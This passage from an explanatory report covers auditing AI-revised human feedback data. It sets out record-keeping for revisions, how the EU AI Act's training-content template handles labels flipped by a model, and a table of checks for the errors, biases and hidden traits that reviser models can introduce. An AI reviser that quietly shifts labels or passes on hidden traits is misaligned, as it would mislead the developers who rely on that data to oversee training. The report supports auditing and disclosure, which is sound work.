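Most of these checks are impossible if the developer has overwritten the original data. For the pair about what to buy a dog for Christmas, a useful record would contain both answers, the original label, an anonymous code for the labeller, the new label, the reviser's name, version and full prompt, its reason for the change, and any audit result. The developer should keep discarded examples in the same way, because the remaining examples can look like untouched human feedback.

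If an audit finds that a reviser handled refusals badly, a developer who kept a record of each revision can restore the original labels for those pairs without redoing the rest. The records also let anyone who receives the dataset count how many of its labels still come from people.

European law requires some public disclosure, but probably not this much. Under the AI Act, companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market must publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Two parts of it are relevant here:

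- *Synthetic data.* The company must state whether it trained directly on another model's outputs, which includes AI feedback used in reinforcement learning, and name or describe the models that produced them. This part excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data".
- *Other sources.* The company describes any remaining data, including datasets that it paid people to label.

The exclusion leaves it unclear how to report corrected feedback. A demonstration that a model has completely rewritten looks like another model's output, so the company should probably declare it as synthetic. A flipped label could count as AI feedback or as cleaning. The template's examples of enrichment, such as image descriptions and depth maps, don't settle the question. A company whose model flipped a quarter of the labels could plausibly argue that the model was only cleaning them, and describe the whole set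 as human-labelled.

The template also doesn't require the exact mix of data, so even a company that declares its use of synthetic data can choose whether to publish what share of its feedback a model changed.

The duty to publish has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

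### What each check can detect

| Check | Can detect | Can't reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves each correction | Obvious errors | Plausible errors and omissions |
| Blind audit of a random sample | Common errors and the overall share of good corrections | Rare biases, biases the auditors share, hidden traits |
| Stratified blind audit | Errors concentrated in the chosen groups | Errors in groups nobody thought to separate |
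| Comparison of labels or texts before and after | Consistent shifts in length, tone, refusals and other measured features | Whether a shift is justified, or features missing from the list |
| Alternative annotator test | A model that agrees with people much less than they agree with each other | Lost minority views, rare biases |
| Training comparison with unrelated revisers | Changes in behaviour, including hidden traits if someone tests for them | Biases that all the revisers share, small effects |
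| Planted-bias test | How often the other checks miss a known bias | Biases unlike the planted ones |
| Records of originals and edits | What changed, and which model changed it | Whether the change was right |
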